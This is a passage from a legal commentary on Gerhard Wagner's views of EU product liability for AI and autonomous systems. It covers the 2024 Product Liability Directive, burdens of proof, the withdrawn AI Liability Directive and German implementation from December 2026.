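The manufacturer may also invoke the development-risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to Borghetti, Margaret Thatcher's government demanded this defence during the negotiations on the 1985 Directive. The compromise let member states exclude it, and the 2024 Directive still does. Wagner sees the defence as further evidence that product liability is a hybrid, because a manufacturer that could not have known of a danger was not careless.

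A manufacturer's defence that nobody could have predicted what its robot would learn should often fail. Engineers know that learning systems can behave unexpectedly, even if they cannot predict each instance, and they can test for such behaviour and set limits. For connected products, the defence also weakens over time, because the manufacturer can discover the problem once the first accidents are on record and can correct it while it still controls the software.

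### What if victims cannot prove a defect?

Wagner offers two alternatives in case the defect requirement proves unworkable for autonomous systems. Legislators could reverse the burden of proof, requiring the manufacturer to show that its product was not defective. This would help victims most where the evidence is unclear. Alternatively, legislators could drop the defect requirement and make manufacturers strictly liable for the harm their autonomous systems cause.

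In the fleet example, strict liability would cost the manufacturer €40 million a year, or €400 a car. A rival with a fleet of the same size and 150 injuries would pay €300 a car. The safer company could charge less, and no court would have to compare their algorithms or decide how many accidents are acceptable. But without a defect requirement, courts would have to limit liability to accidents that result from the machine's behaviour. If a drunk driver crashes into a self-driving car waiting at a red light, the car is involved in the accident, but making its manufacturer pay would not improve safety.

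In 2019 Wagner nevertheless advised legislators to wait and see how courts coped before changing the law. Autonomous systems record what their sensors detect and what the software does, so victims might find it easier to prove a defect than in accidents with ordinary machines. His chapter appeared in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, whose editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), thought it far from certain that strict liability was the right way to deal with the risks of AI.

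Recorded data may show that a car detected a pedestrian two seconds before a collision and did not brake, but not whether a better algorithm was available at a reasonable cost. The manufacturer usually holds the data, so their value to the victim also depends on disclosure rules.

Borghetti estimates from court records that French victims bring about 600 product liability claims a year, while defective products may cause more than 100,000 accidents. On these figures, fewer than one accident in a hundred leads to a claim, compared with nearly one in ten for traffic accidents. The number of accidents is a rough guess, but even a large error would not close the gap. Borghetti doubts that the difficulty of proof alone explains it, since the cost of suing and the need to pursue foreign companies also deter victims. He wants to make suppliers and online marketplaces liable as a matter of principle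 and to reconsider the development-risk defence. Strict liability would remove the need to prove a defect, but victims would still have to find the manufacturer and pay for a lawyer.

Some scholars would go further than Borghetti here. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini (2020) proposes strict liability for whoever can best control and manage a risk. This is close to Wagner's control principle without the defect requirement. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a later study with the same title, proposes strict liability only for high-risk systems, borne by a single responsible operator.

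Economists have a different objection to the defect requirement. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, point to what they call design limitations. A self-driving car's software may not account for an unusually slippery stretch of road or a street that teenagers use for racing. No manufacturer can program every such detail in advance, so a court would not call the omission a defect, and the manufacturer would not have to pay. It would then have little reason to invest in cars that learn about such places and warn each other. Guerra and colleagues report that Steven Shavell, an economist of tort law whom Wagner cites on users' loss of control, thinks current product liability cannot create the best incentives to make and use safer robots.

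Guerra and colleagues also report that in the United States, airlines rather than manufacturers have generally paid for accidents caused by autopilots, which should worry Wagner. One reason is that a product liability claim requires a foreseeable risk, and a system that satisfies the aviation regulator is unlikely to have one. The other is that pilots have a duty to watch the autopilot and take over when necessary. This second reason applies less to self-driving cars, because a passenger reading a newspaper has no such duty.

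Their own solution combines negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers. Roughly, people would pay for accidents caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer would pay when nobody was careless. Wagner's fallback would lead to almost the same result, because he would keep users liable for their own fault. The main difference is that he first wants to find out whether victims can manage with the defect requirement. Waiting does little harm to people hit by cars in Germany, since the keeper's insurer pays them in the meantime. The resident dropped by the care robot has no second defendant, so she has to prove a defect or bear the loss herself.

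## What does Wagner make of the EU's two liability directives?

The 2024 Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a care robot sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. Wagner thinks the new law deserves "much applause" and finds very little in it to regret. He is much less enthusiastic about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the 2024 Directive.

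### What counts as a product, and who has to pay

The 1985 Directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about software. Some held that a program was a product if it came on a disc. Wagner was never convinced by this, and it became irrelevant once people downloaded their programs. The 2024 Directive expressly covers software, even if it runs on the supplier's own computers and customers only subscribe to it. This matters most for stand-alone programs, because most lawyers already considered carmakers liable for the software inside their cars. Volunteers who write open-source software outside any business stay exempt, but a company that sells their code in a package is liable for all of it. In 2022 Wagner preferred to start with standard software and treat programs written for a single customer as services, but the legislators included both.

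They also included "related services", without which a product could not perform one of its functions. One example is live traffic data for a car's navigation system. If the data show the wrong speed limit and the car crashes, the carmaker may be liable, provided it supplied the service or agreed to the connection. It is not liable for a service that the owner connected without its consent. Wagner welcomes this as an application of his principle that liability follows control.

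Suppose a family in Leipzig orders a robot lawnmower online, directly from a seller in Shenzhen, and the mower injures a child. There is no importer, so under the 1985 Directive the family could usually sue only the Chinese manufacturer. Now they can sue the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one. If there is neither a representative nor an importer, they can sue the company that handled the delivery, as long as it did at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the mower. Postal services are exempt.

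A platform that merely brings buyer and seller together is liable only if an average consumer would have taken it for the seller or the seller's principal, and if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month. Wagner defends this narrower liability against a Californian appeal court that held Amazon liable for goods sold by others on its marketplace. He doubts that a platform that never handles the goods is the cheapest cost avoider. But a platform can remove a dangerous mower from its listings at little cost after the first injuries, while the manufacturer in Shenzhen may have no reason to withdraw it.

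Two of the 1985 Directive's limits on compensation have gone. The first excluded €500 of property damage, so a victim with €2,000 of damage could recover €1,500 under the Directive and had to claim the rest under national law, which Wagner calls absurd. The second let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from one defect at €70 million or more, as Germany did but France did not. Supporters of the cap argued that nobody can insure an unlimited liability. Wagner replies that liability for negligence has always been unlimited, and people insure against it up to a limit. He is surprised that industry did not fight to keep the cap. He guesses that Europe now imports so many of its consumer goods that the rules mostly affect foreign manufacturers, whom European trade associations have little reason to defend.

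Under the Directive, claims still expire ten years after the sale unless the victim has already started proceedings. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is now 25 years. Wagner would have abolished the limit for such injuries because some diseases take more than 25 years to appear.

### Why should a delivery van count for less than a family car?

Wagner's main regret is that the Directive does not cover damage to business property. He imagines a bicycle that veers off course because of a mechanical defect, causing a private car and a firm's car to collide as their drivers try to avoid it. Under the Directive, the bicycle's manufacturer must pay for the private car but not for the firm's, although the same defect damaged both and the manufacturer could not have known who would be on the road. In Germany the firm has to rely on the older, fault-based product liability, under which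 the manufacturer of a defective product must show that it was not at fault, so lawyers have to maintain two systems.

The exclusion comes from the idea that product liability exists to protect consumers. Wagner thinks this was wrong even in 1985, and points out that the German fowl plague decision of 1968 concerned damage to a business. This firm had no contract with the bicycle's manufacturer in which to bargain over risk, and its insurance gives the manufacturer no reason to make better bicycles. Both facts weaken a possible defence of the exclusion, which is that firms insure their vans and can bargain with their suppliers over risk.

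The exclusion is odder still for data. The Directive now covers the destruction of private data, which Wagner welcomed as a matter of principle. But when a faulty update deletes a family's holiday photographs, the loss is usually sentimental, and the Directive itself requires compensation only for financial losses. A workshop that loses its order book to the same update may suffer a large loss, yet it gets nothing under the Directive. Wagner reads the rule for data as excluding even a self-employed person who keeps private and business files together, although the Directive covers a house used for both purposes.

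### Is wrong information a defective product?

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the advice was not a product, even though the newspaper was one. A recital in the 2024 Directive likewise classes source code and the content of digital files as mere information.

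This puzzles Wagner, because all software has source code and the Directive expressly covers software. He suggests limiting the exception to pure information, such as an e-book with the same horseradish recipe or an app with wrong advice about which mushrooms are edible.

The mushroom example is harder than Wagner allows. An app that displays a written guide resembles the newspaper. But if the app identifies mushrooms from the user's photographs and mistakes a death cap for a field mushroom, the software has failed at the task people bought it for. It would be strange to hold a carmaker liable for a wrong speed limit on a screen but not the app's developer for this mistake. The same question will arise when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

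### Getting at the evidence

Both of the Commission's 2022 proposals offered victims help through disclosure and presumptions. Suppose the pedestrian hit at dusk can show that the car never braked and that nothing blocked its view. This makes her claim plausible, so a court can order the manufacturer to hand over sensor logs and test reports, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by letting only judges, experts and lawyers see them. Wagner considers this a fair balance, because the victim has no other way to examine the program. Gerald Spindler worried about American-style discovery, in which parties can demand large quantities of documents from each other before trial. Wagner answers that a claimant must first support her claim with evidence, and that in Europe the losing side generally pays the costs.

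German business was less relaxed about the disclosure rules. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the chamber of commerce's statement on the German bill, criticises them on grounds of procedural fairness. But Article 9 of the final Directive, unlike the 2022 draft, also lets a manufacturer obtain evidence from the claimant if it needs this to answer the claim.

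If the manufacturer refuses to disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the car was defective. Article 10 also has the court presume a defect if the victim shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once the defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

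Wagner accepted this much but objected to a further presumption for technically complex cases. The 2022 draft required the victim to show that the product had "contributed" to the harm, and that it was likely to be defective or that a defect was likely to have caused the harm. He could not see what "contributed" might mean other than "caused", which would make the victim prove what the court was supposed to presume. In his view the provision in effect lowered the standard of proof to "more likely than not", and legislators should have said so openly. He also thought it unnecessary, because he saw no reason for a court to assume a defect when the product has not malfunctioned or broken any safety rule and the manufacturer has disclosed everything.

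The final wording of Article 10 meets the first objection, because it no longer mentions contribution, but not the second. To benefit from the presumption, the victim has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and that she faces excessive difficulties in proving it despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The presumption therefore now applies in exactly the situation where Wagner saw no need for it.

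His question has a reasonable answer, which is that a manufacturer can disclose an entire neural network without anyone being able to tell why it mistook a cyclist for a road sign. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a defect at 60 per cent. A German court normally requires something close to certainty and would dismiss the claim. If "likely" in Article 10 means more likely than not, the court would instead presume the defect, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. That is a big change, and Wagner was right that legislators should have called it a lower standard of proof instead of presenting it as a presumption.

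### Do safety rules decide the matter?

The Directive's definition of a defect now also mentions the safety that EU or national law requires. Wagner doubts that this changes much. A very broad reading would make a diesel car that exceeds emission limits defective in every crash, even though excess emissions do not cause crashes. He therefore wants courts to ask whether the broken rule was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Article 10 contains the same restriction.

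In Wagner's view, complying with regulations gives a manufacturer a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect. For example, if a regulation forced delivery robots to stop at once when they lost their connection, and a robot therefore stopped on a tram line, its manufacturer could use the defence. The defence would not cover a robot that passed every test and then ran into a child, because no rule required the robot to do that. Wagner concedes that the legislators may have intended a broader defence, but thinks it would be particularly unsuitable for new technology, whose risks no regulator yet knows.

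### What would the AI Liability Directive have added?

The AI Liability Directive would have changed only how claimants prove fault under national law, without creating new grounds for compensation. Its one distinctive provision concerned causation.

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. The AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, requires the provider of such a high-risk system to train it on suitable data. The provider used records in which hardly any women had held the job, and the software ranks a qualified woman near the bottom. She can prove that the data were unsuitable and that the company rejected her because of the ranking, but she probably can't prove that better data would have led to a higher ranking. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, the court would have presumed that the bad data caused her low ranking if it was reasonably likely that they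 had influenced it, and the provider would have had to rebut that presumption.

The claimant still had to prove everything else, including that national law compensates this kind of harm. Her only shortcut arose if the provider defied a disclosure order. The court would then presume the breach of duty, and could go on to presume that the breach had influenced the ranking. But disclosure was available only for high-risk systems, and for other systems the presumption of causation applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

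Wagner questioned whether the AI Liability Directive was needed alongside the revised Product Liability Directive. The "provider" in the AI Act is essentially the manufacturer in the Product Liability Directive, so both proposals had the same main defendant. Both also offered claimants disclosure of evidence and presumptions, and for an injured pedestrian a presumption of defect is as good as a presumption of fault. The AI Liability Directive's only important addition was to cover users. But users had few duties under the AI Act, such as following the instructions and feeding in relevant data, and the presumptions would not apply to a user who met them.

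Wagner also thought the draft Product Liability Directive dealt with users who override a machine's safety limits, because it treated anyone who substantially modified a product as its manufacturer. The final text weakens this part of his argument. On his own reading in 2024, it covers only people who modify a product and then put it back on the market commercially. A shopkeeper who raises his delivery robot's speed limit and keeps using it is therefore not a manufacturer, and a cyclist injured as a result has to prove under national law that the shopkeeper was at fault. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her, but it would have given her a right to see the robot's settings only if the robot counted as high-risk.

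### Reputation, discrimination and money

Wagner found some use for the proposal in areas that product liability does not cover. These include business property and, more importantly in his view, personality rights (such as privacy and reputation) and purely financial loss (loss that does not result from injury or property damage).

If a chatbot tells people that a teacher has a conviction for theft, the 2024 Directive does not cover the harm to her reputation. Wagner thinks this is right, because a court must weigh her reputation against freedom of speech, and the test for product defects leaves no room for that. She has to rely on national tort law, where easier proof would have been welcome. The rejected job applicant is in a similar position. Wagner was unconvinced that software discriminates more than people do, but thought that the AI Act might lead courts to compensate discrimination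 more readily.

Wagner worried more about financial loss. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a café owner's loan application, she may lose a year's profit, but many legal systems do not compensate her unless the bank broke a rule designed to protect people like her. Wagner expected claimants to find such rules in the AI Act. He warned courts against turning the Act into a source of general liability for careless financial harm, because that could expose a company to an unlimited number of claims.

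Philipp Hacker drew the opposite conclusion from the proposal's narrow scope, and wanted stricter liability to cover harms such as discrimination too. European Parliament's *AI liability directive* summarises the recommendations of the impact study he wrote for Parliament in September 2024. The study proposed including general-purpose AI and ordinary software, combining fault-based with strict liability, and replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. These changes would address Wagner's complaint that the proposal did too little, but hardly his complaint about complexity. Hacker's best point is that the harms product liability doesn't cover, such as a wrongly refused loan or job, are typical of software that has no physical contact with people.

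### The withdrawal

The proposal still seemed to be going ahead in January 2025. Axel Voss, the MEP responsible for it, accepted that it overlapped with product liability but saw enough "loopholes" to continue, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that he planned to finish by February 2026 and opened a six-week consultation on 3 February 2025. Eight days later, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

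The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, and reserved the right to try again or choose another approach. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. She has a point, because the proposal relied on 27 different systems of tort law, but those systems still differ without it. The announcement also came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says this may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

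Parliament was divided over the withdrawal. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* quotes critics who called it a "strategic mistake". In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee sided with the Commission, calling the directive premature and unnecessary and asking the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), and published it on 6 October.

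Wagner wrote in 2024 that it was hard to make an urgent case for the proposal, and he later approved of its withdrawal.

### What applies from 9 December 2026

Germany has met the deadline for the 2024 Directive. The cabinet adopted the bill in December 2025, and the Bundestag passed it in the second week of October 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* describes the bill as the first major reform of German product liability since 1989. Austria is late. Its government consulted on a draft until mid-November but had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

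Wagner had advised member states to extend the new rules to business property when writing them into national law. France had done the same under the 1985 Directive, and the Court of Justice allowed it. Germany seems not to have taken his advice, since the government's bill kept the Directive's exclusion of property that people use only for their work. The delivery firm in Leipzig therefore still has to rely on the general tort provision of the Civil Code.

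A second delay affects the presumptions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. Until then, someone injured by a care robot cannot obtain a presumption of defect by showing that its manufacturer broke the AI Act's rules on training data or robustness. She can still obtain one by showing a breach of older safety laws, an obvious malfunction or a refusal to disclose evidence. The delay would have affected the AI Liability Directive more, because its presumption against providers of high-risk systems required a breach of the postponed duties.

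### Liability or regulation?

Wagner prefers liability to detailed regulation like the AI Act. Regulators have to define a safe system in advance, knowing little about the risks of AI or the cost of avoiding them, whereas courts can examine what went wrong after an accident and what would have prevented it. He thinks the Act's requirements, such as transparency, human oversight and accuracy, are so vague that they will certainly produce expensive paperwork and may not prevent much harm.

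For this argument he cites a 1984 article by Steven Shavell, which also explains that regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably never be sued. Both conditions may hold for AI. A start-up with €100,000 in the bank has little to fear from a €10 million judgment, and if Borghetti's rough estimate for France is right, hardly any victims of defective products sue. Applicants whom software has unfairly rejected may never learn of it. Liability is a weak tool in these cases, though it works better than regulation for a large carmaker whose accidents end up in police reports.

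Wagner doubts whether the EU needed to legislate on product liability yet. He thinks the Court of Justice could have interpreted "movable" to include software, private property to include data, and "importer" to include the companies that store and ship foreign goods. It could also have moved the time for judging defects to when the manufacturer loses control. In 2022 Wagner had acknowledged that this approach would mean years of uncertainty while the courts decided the cases. Interpretation also could not have removed a €500 deduction from the text of the 1985 Directive or given victims a right to the manufacturer's test reports.
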